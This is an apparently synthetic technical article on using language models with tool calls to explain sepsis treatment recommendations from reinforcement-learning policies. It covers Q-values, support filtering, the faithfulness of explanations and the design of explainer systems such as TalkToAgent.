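# Language models that explain reinforcement-learning treatment recommendations by querying the policy

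## Learned treatment policies and what it means to explain one

A learned treatment policy is a rule that takes a patient's recorded condition and returns a treatment. A computer learns the rule from earlier patients' records, usually by reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning for sequences of decisions with delayed consequences. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) reviews policies for sepsis, mechanical ventilation, anaesthesia, radiotherapy and blood sugar control, most still far from routine use.

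Such a policy chooses a dose by comparing numbers and gives no reason, so a clinician who doubts the dose has no argument to examine. One remedy is to connect the policy to a language model. When the clinician asks why the policy recommends a certain drug, the language model runs functions that read out the policy's numbers, then answers in prose. Whether that answer is true depends on what the policy computes.

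### The sepsis dosing problem

Sepsis is life-threatening organ dysfunction that follows a severe infection. Doctors in intensive care support the circulation with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Excess fluid can collect in the tissues and harm the organs, and the best treatment strategy remains uncertain. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) trained a policy, known as the AI Clinician, for these two treatments, and most later work has kept its general set-up.

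The *state* is everything about the patient that the policy takes as input at one moment. The AI Clinician divides each stay into four-hour steps. It uses the measurements from each step (age, vital signs, laboratory values, ventilator settings, recent treatment) to assign the patient to one of 750 clusters of similar patients. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) instead uses a neural network that takes 38 features per step and condenses the patient's history so far into a short list of numbers.

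These choices change the recommendations. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) sorted patients into 100 clusters, learned a policy, and then repeated the clustering from other random starting points. The new policies matched the first on about 26% of treatment choices. With 200 clusters, the match with the original policy fell to about 14%. The four-hour step is also a convention. Eleven of the thirteen sepsis studies that Sun and Tang list use it, but when they compared one-, two-, four- and eight-hour steps, the two shortest did better in one of their two training set-ups.

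The *action* is the treatment for the next step. Researchers usually divide each drug's dose into five levels, the lowest being none, which gives a grid of 5 × 5 = 25 possible treatments. At four-hour steps, Sun and Tang use these levels:

| Level | Fluids over four hours (mL) | Vasopressor (µg per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none |
| 1 | under 500 | under 0.08 |
| 2 | 500 to under 1,000 | 0.08 to under 0.20 |
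| 3 | 1,000 to under 2,000 | 0.20 to under 0.45 |
| 4 | 2,000 or more | 0.45 or more |

Antibiotics, surgery and everything else the patient receives lie outside the grid.

The *reward* is a number that scores what happens. In the usual sepsis design, it is zero until the end of the recorded course, when it is higher if the patient survives than if the patient dies. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At the common setting of 0.99, a reward twelve steps away counts for about 89% of its full value. The *return* is the discounted sum of all rewards from now on. The *policy*, written π, is the rule that maps each state to a treatment, or to a probability for each treatment.

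The quantity at the centre of the whole scheme is the *Q-value*. It is the expected return from giving treatment *a* in state *s* now and following a stated policy afterwards:

Q(s, a) = E[ r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + … ]

Here r₀ is the reward at the present step, r₁ the reward at the next, and E the average over the ways the patient's course might run. Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, also give the recursive form that learning programs rely on:

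Q(s, a) = r₀ + γ E[ Q(s′, a′) ]

where s′ is the next state and a′ the treatment that the policy gives there. The program starts from arbitrary estimates and adjusts them until the two sides roughly agree. A policy that aims for the highest return then gives, in each state, the treatment with the highest Q-value.

Interpreting a Q-value as a clinical forecast requires knowing the reward. The AI Clinician's reward is +100 for survival at 90 days and −100 for death, so without discounting, a Q-value of 60 corresponds to an 80% chance of survival. Sun and Tang score survival as 100 and death as 0, so the same Q-value corresponds to a 60% chance. Discounting also changes the scale. Gottesman and colleagues calculated that in their cohort, with a discount factor of 0.95 and an average stay of thirteen steps, the observed mortality of 21% under the doctors' care corresponds to a value of about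 30, and a value of 50 would mean that no patient dies. Other designs add smaller rewards along the way for improvements in lactate or in SOFA, a score of organ failure, so their Q-values can't be converted into chances of survival.

### Learning from records

Treatment policies come from *offline reinforcement learning*, also called batch reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from a fixed set of records and never acts. A program learning a video game can try moves and observe the results, but nobody can let one try doses on septic patients. At each step, the records show the outcome of the treatment that clinicians gave the patient, but not what would have happened under the other 24 options in the grid.

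A neural network returns a Q-value for every treatment, including those it has no data on, and some of these guesses are far too high. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) named this problem *extrapolation error* in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*. In one of their experiments, on a simulated hopping robot, two copies of the same algorithm learned from identical data, but only one had chosen the actions that produced the data. The other performed much worse in every trial, and its value estimates became unstable. During live learning, the program corrects an inflated value when it tries the action and gets a poor result. It can't do this offline, so the inflated values remain, and a search for the highest Q-value tends to select them.

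A remedy requires measuring what the data cover. The *behaviour policy* is the estimated probability that clinicians in the records gave each treatment in a given state. Sun and Tang estimate it by finding the recorded states most similar to the current one and checking how often clinicians gave each treatment in them. A treatment has good *support* when the records contain many cases of it being given in similar states.

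*Batch-constrained Q-learning* rules out treatments with too little support in the data before it compares values. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues, 2019) gives the version for a fixed list of actions. The algorithm divides each treatment's behaviour-policy probability by that of the most common treatment in the same state and discards every treatment whose ratio does not exceed a threshold τ. It then chooses the remaining treatment with the highest Q-value. It applies the same filter during training, so that inflated values for unsupported treatments do not distort the value estimates for earlier states. The method is ordinary Q-learning when τ is 0 and imitates the clinicians when τ is 1.

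Some invented numbers show how much the filter decides:

| Treatment | Behaviour policy | Ratio to the commonest | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 1.00 | 61 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.60 | 64 |
| C | 0.12 | 0.24 | 70 |
| D | 0.02 | 0.04 | 83 |

Ordinary Q-learning recommends D, based on very little data. With τ at 0.3, only A and B pass the filter, and the recommendation is B. The statement "the policy chose B because it had the highest Q-value" would be false, because B had the highest Q-value only among the treatments that clinicians gave often enough to pass the filter. Sun and Tang apply their cut-off to the probability itself instead of the ratio; at a cut-off of 0.10, C also passes and is recommended.

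The method is still used on the sepsis grid, for example in *medR* (2026), a study of reward design that uses one-hour steps. Its caution limits what it can learn. If clinicians never gave the best treatment in some state, no amount of data will let the algorithm find it, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out.

A Q-value can also be wrong where the data provide good support. Suppose doctors gave high vasopressor doses to patients who looked sicker than their charts indicated, and those patients died more often. The Q-value of the high dose would drop because of severity that the state does not record. Zhao argues that conservative algorithms limit extrapolation but cannot repair a causal effect that the data fail to identify. The usual checks have the same weakness because they rely on the same recorded states. They include off-policy evaluation, which estimates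 from old records how well a new policy would perform, and ensemble disagreement, which is the spread of Q-values among separately trained networks.

### The explainer and its tools

A language model produces text piece by piece, having learned from a very large body of writing which continuations are likely. It has no access to a policy's numbers unless it can get them through a *tool call*. In a tool call, the model writes a structured request that names a function and its arguments, for example to get the Q-values for one patient at eight in the morning. Ordinary software runs the function and returns the result as text, which the model can then use in its writing. The *tool record* lists the functions the model called, the arguments it gave, and the results. *Reinforcement Learning enhanced Online Adaptive Clinical Decision Support* (Qin, Yu and Wang, 2025) describes a system of this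 kind around a batch-constrained policy, though it uses synthetic patients and five treatments and does not cover sepsis. The language model in this role is the *explainer*. It explains a recommendation made by the policy, unlike in the much better studied case where a language model explains its own answer.

### Faithful, plausible, clinically correct

*Faithfulness* is agreement between an explanation and what the policy computed. *Plausibility* is how convincing the explanation is to a reader. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urged NLP researchers to keep the two apart, because an explanation can have either without the other. A third standard, *clinical correctness*, matters as much in medicine. It requires that the treatment suit the patient and that the reasons for it be medically sound. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes Camburu's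 definition of faithfulness, which excludes this kind of correctness because a sound argument for solving a task exists regardless of how any model solved it.

The smallest faithful explanation of a batch-constrained policy's recommendation gives the patient's state as the policy received it, the treatments that passed the support filter, their Q-values, and the treatment with the highest Q-value. That explanation can be accurate even when the recommendation is terrible. When Gottesman and colleagues applied a standard algorithm to sepsis records, the learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients in the data had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. The records held no comparable untreated patients whose outcomes could have lowered the estimated value of minimal treatment. An explainer that reported this would be faithful,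 and it would give the doctor good grounds to reject the recommendation.

In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) found a more specific case in a replica of the AI Clinician. In one state, where nearly all measurements were close to normal, clinicians most often gave 30 mL of fluid and no vasopressor. The policy recommended 848 mL and a vasopressor at 0.13 µg per kg per minute. The state occurred 632 times in the training data, and clinicians chose the most common treatment 161 times and the policy's treatment 6 times. The AI Clinician's own filter kept the policy's treatment because it excluded only transitions with fewer than five occurrences. Batch-constrained Q-learning instead uses the ratio of a treatment's frequency to that of the most common treatment. Here the ratio is 6/161, so any threshold above about 0.04 would have removed the policy's treatment.

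One patient whom Ji and colleagues followed through this state was recovering well from coronary bypass surgery, but her radiology notes mentioned signs of fluid in the lungs, which the extra fluid would probably have made worse. Her case also shows that a sound clinical argument for a recommendation can be unrelated to how the policy reached it. If the policy had recommended the small dose, an explainer with access to her notes could have justified it by citing the fluid in her lungs, and any intensive-care doctor would have accepted the reasoning. But the AI Clinician's state doesn't include radiology reports, so the finding could not have entered the calculation directly. The doctor would have wrongly believed that the policy takes such findings into account, and might have trusted it with the next patient because of that.

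Some systems have this separation built in. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) use one language model to propose treatments from the 25-cell grid and a numerical network to choose among them by estimated value. Once the choice is final, a separately trained language model writes the rationale from the patient's recent history. The rationale therefore cannot change the dose, but it might not reflect why the network chose it. It may correctly cite a falling blood pressure and argue well from it, even though the network ranked the candidates on some other pattern in its twenty input variables.

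An explainer could have done worse with the bypass patient by defending the 848 mL on the grounds that early circulatory support protects the organs after heart surgery. That sounds plausible, but it isn't why the policy recommended the dose, and it is bad advice for her. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that the worst case of all may be a judge who reads a plausible but unfaithful explanation of a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. A faithful explanation can also waste good advice if nobody at the bedside understands it. A policy like Sun and Tang's works on a compressed state whose numbers have no clinical names, so a true account of why one Q-value exceeds another may mean nothing to a clinician, even when the dose is right. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) warns that a faithful explanation can be too technical to act on, and that a language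 model putting it into plain words may leave things out or invent causes.

Meeting one standard does not guarantee meeting another, and a correct recommendation may come with an unfaithful explanation. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) tested several language models on 150 questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination and found that explanations of correct answers were often less faithful than explanations of wrong ones. The models were explaining their own answers, not the recommendations of a treatment policy.

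Plausibility, faithfulness and clinical correctness have to be assessed in different ways. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that doctors' ratings of an explanation measure only plausibility, because a reader who could tell whether the explanation matched the model would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Faithfulness has to be measured by comparing the explanation with the policy itself, and they recommend that researchers treat it as a matter of degree and ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for its use. For clinical correctness, experts have to judge the treatment independently of the policy's Q-values, because those are the estimates being checked. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) provides an example in which experts rated the quality of the treatments in the cells of a dosing grid. The highest-rated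 cell counted as the optimal decision, so the researchers could calculate how often clinicians would have reached the best treatment by always agreeing with the advice.

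## How a clinician's question becomes tool calls and an answer

There are several steps between the clinician's question and the explainer's answer, and a mistake at any of them can produce a wrong answer that still sounds fluent and confident.

### One question from start to finish

In the example above, which uses invented numbers for four treatments, the policy recommended B with the filter's threshold at 0.3. A clinician asks why the policy did not recommend C.

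Software first assembles the *patient context*, a block of text with the patient's measurements and recent treatments. The language model receives this text, the question, and a definition of every function it may call. A definition (also invented) might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "compare_treatments",
  "description": "Q-values and support for chosen treatments at one time step",
  "parameters": {
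    "patient_id": "text",
    "step_start": "clock time at which the step begins",
    "treatments": "list of treatment codes"
  }
}
```

The language model can't inspect the code behind the function, so it has to judge from the name and description whether the function fits the question. It also has to supply the arguments. The clinician mentioned only C, but a useful comparison needs B as well, and the time has to match the recommendation under discussion. The model then writes the call:

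```json
{
  "name": "compare_treatments",
  "arguments": {
    "patient_id": "P107",
    "step_start": "08:00",
    "treatments": ["B", "C"]
  }
}
```

A separate program checks the call against the definition, runs the function and returns the result:

```json
{
  "policy_version": 12,
  "recommended": "B",
  "threshold": 0.3,
  "B": {"q_value": 64, "ratio_to_commonest": 0.60, "passes_filter": true},
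  "C": {"q_value": 70, "ratio_to_commonest": 0.24, "passes_filter": false}
}
```

The program adds this result to the language model's input, and the model either makes another call or writes its answer. Here it could answer that C has the higher Q-value, 70 against 64, but clinicians gave C only 24% as often as the most common treatment in similar states, so the filter removed it. A citation links each number in the answer to the call that returned it, so the clinician can look it up in the tool record.

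The quality of the answer depends on what the programmer made the function return. If it returned only the Q-values, the policy would seem to have picked the worse of two treatments, and the explainer would have only general medical knowledge to explain that choice. It might write that C is more harmful to the kidneys, even though kidney effects played no part in the calculation.

*Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives the full definition of a `simulation` function for the 25-cell sepsis grid. The function accepts up to three treatments per call and passes them to a learned model of patient dynamics, which predicts how the patient would respond to each. The language model writes each treatment as a pair of levels from 0 to 4, with the vasopressor first and the fluids second, so [3, 1] means a high vasopressor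 dose with little fluid. If the language model reverses the order, the call still fits the definition, and the function returns a prediction for a different treatment without an error message.

In that system, the language model chooses the treatment itself and commits to it by calling another function, `prescription`. An explainer can use the same kind of simulation but doesn't need a function that prescribes.

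### The system of Qin and colleagues

The 2025 system of Qin and colleagues works in much this way. Their Algorithm 1 has these steps:

1. Take the clinician's question, the patient's current state and the patient's history.
2. Format the state and history as text, the patient context.
3. Select the relevant tools from the question and the context.
4. Run each selected tool on the patient's state and store its result.
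5. Have the language model generate an explanation from the context, the results and the question.
6. Return the explanation with citations.

The answer must cite the tool outputs, contain no invented patient data, and be at most 1,200 words long. In the experiments, the language model ran on a local server. Clinicians can ask it questions in a consultation mode. The system also produces a written report with the recommended treatment, a comparison with the alternatives, and a rationale.

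In step 4, each tool receives only the patient's state, which is enough to look up the recommended treatment. A question such as "why not C?" needs either an argument naming C or a tool that returns figures for every treatment, which is practical with the five treatments in this system. For a question about a course of treatment, the tool call has to specify which course the clinician means, because three consecutive steps on the sepsis grid allow 25 × 25 × 25 = 15,625 courses. The digital twin, the learned model that predicts how this patient's state would change under a treatment, also needs the patient's earlier states and treatments. Algorithm 1 puts this history into the language model's context but does not pass it to the tools.

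Nothing checks the explanation between steps 5 and 6. A program could enforce the word limit and confirm that citations are present, but it would be much harder to check that a sentence agrees with the output it cites or to catch an invented measurement. Qin and colleagues state the constraints without describing how the system enforces them, and they report no test of whether the explanations met them. Their experiments measure the policy's return, response time, compliance with safety rules and rate of requests for expert input, all on synthetic patients.

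The recommendation can also come from more than one calculation. The policy trained on old records applies the support filter. The formula for live use skips the filter, averages the Q-values of five networks, and picks the treatment with the highest average. A set of safety rules can then replace that choice with a more conservative one. The system also keeps learning, and it updated its networks 80 times in the test with a stream of patients. An explanation of a recommendation made at eight o'clock therefore has to use the version of the policy running then and the rule that produced the final choice, but Algorithm 1 has no argument for either.

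A later version, which Qin, Sood and colleagues (2026), in *Treatment Response Optimized Clinical Decision Support AI System via Digital Twin Simulation*, tested on real records, covers 587 patients with ovarian cancer from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public research collection. The policy chooses among 47 treatment combinations, and the reward is 1 if the patient becomes tumour-free and 0 otherwise. Anyone can use the system through a public web page. It keeps the same output constraints and names three functions for the language model:

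- retrieval of the optimal action, meaning the treatment the policy recommends
- simulation of a trajectory, meaning the patient's predicted course according to the digital twin
- feature importance, meaning how much each part of the state contributed

None of these names suggests a list of the treatments that the support filter removed, which the clinician asking about C would need.

The paper includes a sample report for one patient. The treatment she received, platinum with a taxane, ranks first of ten options, with a predicted response score of 0.0086. The report also lists the number of copies of five cancer-related genes, such as BRCA1 and TP53, which the researchers include as background and not as causes of the recommendation. They describe the patient state as age, tumour stage and grade, earlier treatment, general fitness and similar items, plus some unspecified reserved features,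 but they don't name gene copies. A clinician who sees the gene copies in the same report as the recommendation could easily assume that the policy used them, as with the radiology notes of the bypass patient.

Experts in gynaecological oncology and clinical trial design reviewed the reports and found the recommendations generally plausible. They particularly valued the scores for alternative treatments. The paper doesn't report ratings or the number of reviewers. The policy's recommendation matched the recorded treatment in all five example cases, which is some evidence that the policy agrees with past practice but doesn't test the explanations. Neither the 2025 nor the 2026 paper measures faithfulness.

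### Choosing the function and its arguments

The idea of questioning a model in ordinary language predates these systems. *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) describes a system for questioning classifiers, such as one that predicts diabetes. A language model translates the user's question into a small command language, with operations such as selecting patients over 30, raising their body mass index by 10 and running the prediction again. Software executes the command and inserts the results into prewritten sentences, so the language model cannot add an invented reason to the answer.

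TalkToModel blocks any output that does not fit the grammar of its command language, but a grammatical command can still mistranslate the question. The best translator produced exactly the right command for 63.5% to 76.8% of test questions, depending on the dataset. When the translation is wrong, the system correctly answers a different question from the one the user asked. Even so, in a study with 45 healthcare workers, 91.8% of the answers they gave with TalkToModel were correct, compared with 66.1% with a conventional dashboard. The study's questions were about a diabetes classifier and had fixed answers, and none concerned treatment.

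*TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) brought the approach to reinforcement learning. Its policy sets the voltage of two pumps to keep the lower two of four connected water tanks at target levels. Five copies of a language model, each with its own instructions, share the work. The *coordinator* picks a function and fills in its arguments, and the *explainer* interprets the results for the user. When a question needs new code, a *coder* writes it, an *evaluator* checks that it does what the user asked, and a *debugger* suggests repairs.

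The functions cover the influence of each state variable, the expected future rewards, and three kinds of what-if question. A user can ask about a different action ("why not set pump 1 to 2.5 volts?"), a different style of control ("why not act more conservatively?") or an entirely different policy, such as a simple on-off switch. Kim and colleagues wrote 90 test questions and ran them ten times with each of four language models. The coordinator chose the right kind of function this often:

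| Language model | With example questions | With function descriptions only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 97.5% | 96.6% |
| GPT-4o | 96.6% | 95.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 93.3% | 91.8% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 88.7% | 85.0% |

Most of the errors involved questions about the style of control, and some were harmless because, for instance, a request to "keep the same action" could go to more than one function. GPT-4.1 also filled in every argument correctly, helped by instructions that warned against particular mistakes, such as dividing the time in the question by the length of a time step or rescaling values that the function already rescales. A sepsis system would need similar warnings, because clinicians give clock times and doses in millilitres or micrograms, while the policy uses four-hour steps and five dose levels.

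Current language models are considerably stronger than GPT-4.1, so choosing among a handful of well-described tools is probably not the weakest part of such a system. The perfect score for arguments is a less reliable guide, because it comes from one water-tank system and questions its developers wrote. In *System 1 agents*, Tzanis and Klontzas (2026) ran a harder test, with 157 tools for medical imaging and biomedical research and nine language models small enough to run on a single graphics card. A hospital might choose models of this size to keep patient data on site. Depending on the model and its configuration, between 5.5% and 19.7% of the calls contained at least one invented value, most often a setting the user had never mentioned.

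The models did worst when the request left out something the tool required. They handled at most 5.7% of these requests correctly, and the worst model invented the missing value in 62.1%. Clinicians' questions are often incomplete too. For example, "What if we gave more fluid?" omits the amount and duration. If the explainer silently picks 1,000 mL over four hours, the simulation runs normally and the clinician gets an answer about a dose they may not have had in mind. *MedMCP-Calc* (2026) tests a related difficulty with 118 clinical scenarios whose questions include a goal but not the name of the calculator to use.

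Tzanis and Klontzas propose a design that prevents invented values in tool calls. Ordinary code turns each part of the call into a multiple-choice question, with options taken from the request and the function's definition, and a model picks among them. If a required value is missing, the system asks the user for it. None of its 10,888 calls contained an invented value, and it handled 86.2% to 93.7% of the incomplete requests correctly. The model can still pick the wrong option, for example by putting a number from the request into the wrong argument. The best version of the system chose the right tool, or correctly declined to use one, for 97.0% of requests, compared with about 95% for the best ordinary language model. The method produces only the call, so a system would still need templates or a language model to write the explanation.

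### When the explainer has to write code

Some questions can't be answered with a ready-made function. In TalkToAgent, if a user wants to compare the policy with an on-off controller, the coder writes a program for that controller. If the program crashes, the debugger reads the error message and suggests a correction, and the coder tries again. Once the program runs, the evaluator compares its behaviour with the request. If the two don't match, for example because the code did not set a pump to its maximum every time the water fell below the stated level, the evaluator reports the problem to the debugger. The system stops after ten attempts.

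Kim and colleagues tried this on ten requests, seven times each. The debugger reduced both the average number of attempts and the number of failures. Without it, the coder often repeated the same error until it ran out of attempts. The evaluator's feedback matters more for explanation, because it flags programs that run without errors but do the wrong thing. But the evaluator is also a language model, and the experiment doesn't show how many wrong programs it accepted.

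The system checks code in this way but has no equivalent check for explanations. Kim and colleagues assessed those qualitatively, by presenting and discussing examples. In one example, the level error in tank 2 contributed most to the voltage of pump 1, according to the function that measures each state variable's influence. The explainer reported this correctly but added that the policy was adjusting pump 1 to correct tank 2, a claim about purpose that was not in the function's output. The researchers also corrected an error in that function, after which the results and the explanation changed slightly. An explainer is unlikely to detect such an error if the wrong numbers look reasonable.

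TalkToAgent differs from a hospital system in two ways that limit what it shows about treatment policies. Its what-if answers come from a simulator of tanks whose physics is well understood, while a hospital system has to rely on a digital twin learned from records. Its policy also outputs the pump voltages directly, whereas the sepsis policies choose actions by comparing Q-values. Kim and colleagues leave policies of that kind to future work.

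### Fixed or free choice of tools

Developers can avoid errors in tool choice by not letting the language model choose tools. *PHO-Agents*, a system for predicting health outcomes, always runs its predictive model first and then finds the three features that contributed most to the prediction. It inserts the prediction and these features into a standard description of the patient and passes that to the language model. Yeh, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing large language model clinical support information*, likewise give language models a predicted risk and the contribution of each feature for patients in critical care. A system for pain management after abdominal surgery, in *Explainable artificial intelligence for postoperative analgesia risk stratification and clinical decision support*, gives the language model only the predicted probabilities and the feature contributions, and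 forbids it from making new diagnoses, treatment recommendations or causal claims.

Giving the explainer a fixed set of information for every patient simplifies testing, but the developers have to anticipate the clinician's questions. If they supply only the recommended treatment and the most influential features, the language model has no figures for answering the clinician's question about C. It should then decline to answer, but it may instead produce a plausible answer from general medical knowledge.

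When the language model is free to choose, it selects functions to suit the question. Imrie, Rauba and van der Schaar (2025), in *Redefining digital health interfaces with large language models*, built such a system for cardiovascular risk. Its tools include a standard risk calculator, a machine-learning model with a function for feature contributions, and clinical guidelines. In one example, the system calculates a patient's ten-year risk as 13.3%. When the user asks what would happen if the patient's systolic blood pressure fell to 110, the system reruns the calculator with that value and reports 8.9%. A "source" view shows which tool ran and with what input, so the user can confirm that the number came from the calculator and that the right value was changed.

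The system answered 126 of 127 questions correctly. The same language models without tools got 44% and 50% right. Much of the gap comes from questions that no language model could answer unaided, such as the output of a particular risk model. *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?* reports that Goodell and colleagues found a similar effect for clinical calculations, with purpose-built calculators cutting wrong answers from 64% to 4.8% for systems based on GPT models. These results support leaving arithmetic to tools. They are less informative about explanations of a policy, because a risk score or a guideline provides a correct answer to compare with. Imrie and colleagues also left out badly posed questions and did not test the system with clinicians.

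### One pass or repeated calls

Algorithm 1 selects all its tools before running any of them. Imrie and colleagues use a loop known as ReAct, in which the language model alternates between written reasoning and tool calls, and each result can influence the next call. This suits questions whose difficulty becomes clear only after some tools have run. Suppose the first call shows that B and another permitted treatment have Q-values of 64 and 63. The sensible next step is to check the ensemble disagreement, since a gap of one point may mean little. Algorithm 1 would run that check only if it had selected it at the start.

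Repeated calls can also worsen a language model's treatment choices. Wu and colleagues let three general-purpose models try out sepsis treatments in their simulator before choosing one. By one off-policy estimate, access to the simulator raised the return of GPT-4.1-mini from 6.13 to 7.61 but lowered that of Gemini-3-Flash from 8.17 to 4.05. The models tended to favour treatments that improved the next few hours, such as by quickly raising blood pressure, despite later harm from too much fluid or vasopressor. When the models also had guideline advice, between 7.1% and 10.3% of sampled episodes contained an overdose. The rate was 0.8% for a smaller model that the researchers trained specifically to use the simulator. Its training included a penalty for querying the simulator repeatedly without reaching a decision.

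Unlike these models, which chose treatments, an explainer cannot change the dose. But it receives the same kind of output, and could present a predicted rise in blood pressure over four hours as the reason for a dose that the policy chose for its long-run return.

Adding steps does not by itself make an explanation more faithful to the model it describes. In *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) compared a single prompt with a fixed sequence of four prompts that interpret the data, apply guidelines, consider possible causes, and write the explanation. They scored each explanation from 0 to 1 on how much its factors overlapped with the three features that contributed most to the prediction. The single prompt scored 0.171 and the four-step version 0.077, although the four-step explanations used clinical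 guidelines much more. The comparison covers only 14 patients and one small language model, and the confidence intervals overlap. The low scores are unsurprising, because both versions received the patient's data and the predicted risk but not the feature contributions, which extra reasoning steps could not supply.

The choice of language model matters too. In emergency-department cases, *A Multi-Agent Framework for Interpreting Multivariate Physiological Time Series* (2026) found that dividing the work into steps with tools improved the explanations given by medically specialised models and by models without built-in reasoning. Reasoning models did well without this arrangement but often gave less relevant explanations with it.

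For a treatment policy, the two designs can work together. Software can first run the same function for every question, returning the recommendation, the policy version, the filter's decisions and the Q-values. The language model can then make a limited number of further calls. If it picks the wrong function, it still has the basic facts about the recommendation. None of these studies tests that combination on a treatment policy.

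## What tools can report about why a treatment was chosen

A tool returns numbers, and the explainer has to turn them into sentences. Some sentences follow from the numbers, while others depend on facts that the tool never computed. Four invented treatments, with different figures from those used above, show the difference:

| Treatment | Mean Q-value | Behaviour probability |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.62 | 0.08 |
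| B | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| D | 0.70 | 0.01 |

The Q-values are means over an ensemble of networks. The support filter keeps every treatment with a behaviour probability of at least 0.05, so A, B and C pass, and the policy recommends A. The reward combines survival with smaller rewards for improvements in SOFA and lactate, so a Q-value of 0.62 does not mean a 62% chance of survival.

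### Q-values, support and the decision rule

A Q-value tool takes the patient's state and returns an estimate for each treatment. The margin is the recommended treatment's Q-value minus the runner-up's, and here A leads B by 0.02. An explainer can write that A has the highest estimated value among the treatments clinicians gave at least 5% of the time in similar states, narrowly ahead of B. It can't write that A had the highest value of all the treatments, because D had the highest and the filter removed it. If the tool returned only the treatments that passed the filter, the explainer could make this mistake without contradicting any number it had received.

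The margin compares giving A now with giving B now, with the policy choosing every later treatment in both cases. If the team intends to return to its usual practice at the next step, neither Q-value describes what will happen. Both Q-values are also averages over patients with the same recorded state, so a lead of 0.02 doesn't show that A is better for this patient.

The units of Q-values can also make them hard to interpret. Qin and colleagues standardise their rewards before training by subtracting the average reward in the training data and dividing by the standard deviation. A Q-value in their system is a discounted sum of these standardised rewards. It can rank treatments, but a difference of 0.02 does not translate directly into deaths, blood pressure or anything else a clinician measures.

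A behaviour probability depends on the settings of the model that estimates it. Sun and Tang tried different numbers of neighbouring states and different distance measures, and kept the combination that best predicted which treatments clinicians gave. If the model uses 100 neighbours, A's probability of 0.08 represents eight recorded decisions and D's 0.01 represents one. A slightly different neighbourhood might contain only four cases of A, in which case A would fail the filter and the policy would recommend B.

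The probability indicates that clinicians gave A in about 8% of similar recorded states. It doesn't show that they considered A unsafe in the other 92%, or that D is harmful. The explainer also has to avoid confusing this probability with the policy's probability of giving the treatment that the clinician gave. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) measures the latter and treats a high value as a sign that the clinician's choice was reasonable by the policy's standards.

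Sometimes the patient's state is itself rare in the data, not just one of the treatments given in it. The policy in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2017) used vasopressors sparingly, as physicians did, but its choices differed from theirs in patients with high SOFA scores, probably because the data held very few such cases. The paper suggests that using the model for decision support in those patients might not be reasonable. A nearest-neighbour model still returns behaviour probabilities for them, because every state has nearest neighbours, however distant. A support tool should therefore return the distance to the neighbours along with the probabilities.

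Even a complete list of values and probabilities doesn't explain the recommendation, because different rules turn the same numbers into different treatments:

| Rule | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Highest Q-value among treatments with a probability of at least 0.05 | A |
| Highest Q-value among treatments given at least 0.3 times as often as the commonest | B |
| Highest ensemble mean, with no filter | D |

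The system of Qin and colleagues drops the filter in live use, so with these numbers its recommendation would change from A to D when it went live, even though nothing about the patient had changed. The tool therefore has to return the rule that ran, its threshold and any safety override.

### Why not B?

The answer to "why not this treatment?" differs for B, C and D. B and C passed the filter, but their Q-values are lower than A's, by 0.02 and 0.21 respectively. D has a higher Q-value than A but failed the filter. Software can also rerun the rule with other settings. A threshold above 0.08 would have removed A and left B as the recommendation, while a threshold of 0.01 or less would have let D through. These answers are exact because the software only repeats the policy's own arithmetic.

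A clinician may instead ask what would have to be different about the patient for the policy to recommend B. The tool changes an entry in the state, for instance raising the mean blood pressure from 58 to 70, and runs the policy again. If the output is now B, the explainer can report that the policy would have recommended B for a recorded pressure of 70. This doesn't show that B will be the right treatment once the pressure reaches 70, because by then the patient's lactate, urine output and recent doses, which the tool held fixed, will have changed too.

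Neither kind of answer explains what A's extra 0.02 consists of. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, divide the reward into meaningful types and estimate a separate Q-value for each. The total is their sum:

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Q_K(s, a)

Some sepsis policies have a reward that suits this method. *medDreamer* (2025), for example, scores changes in SOFA and lactate at each step and survival at the end. With a reward of that kind, the Q-values of A and B might divide as follows (again, the numbers are invented):

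| Component | A | B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | 0.45 | 0.50 | −0.05 |
| SOFA | 0.12 | 0.07 | +0.05 |
| Lactate | 0.05 | 0.03 | +0.02 |
| Total | 0.62 | 0.60 | +0.02 |

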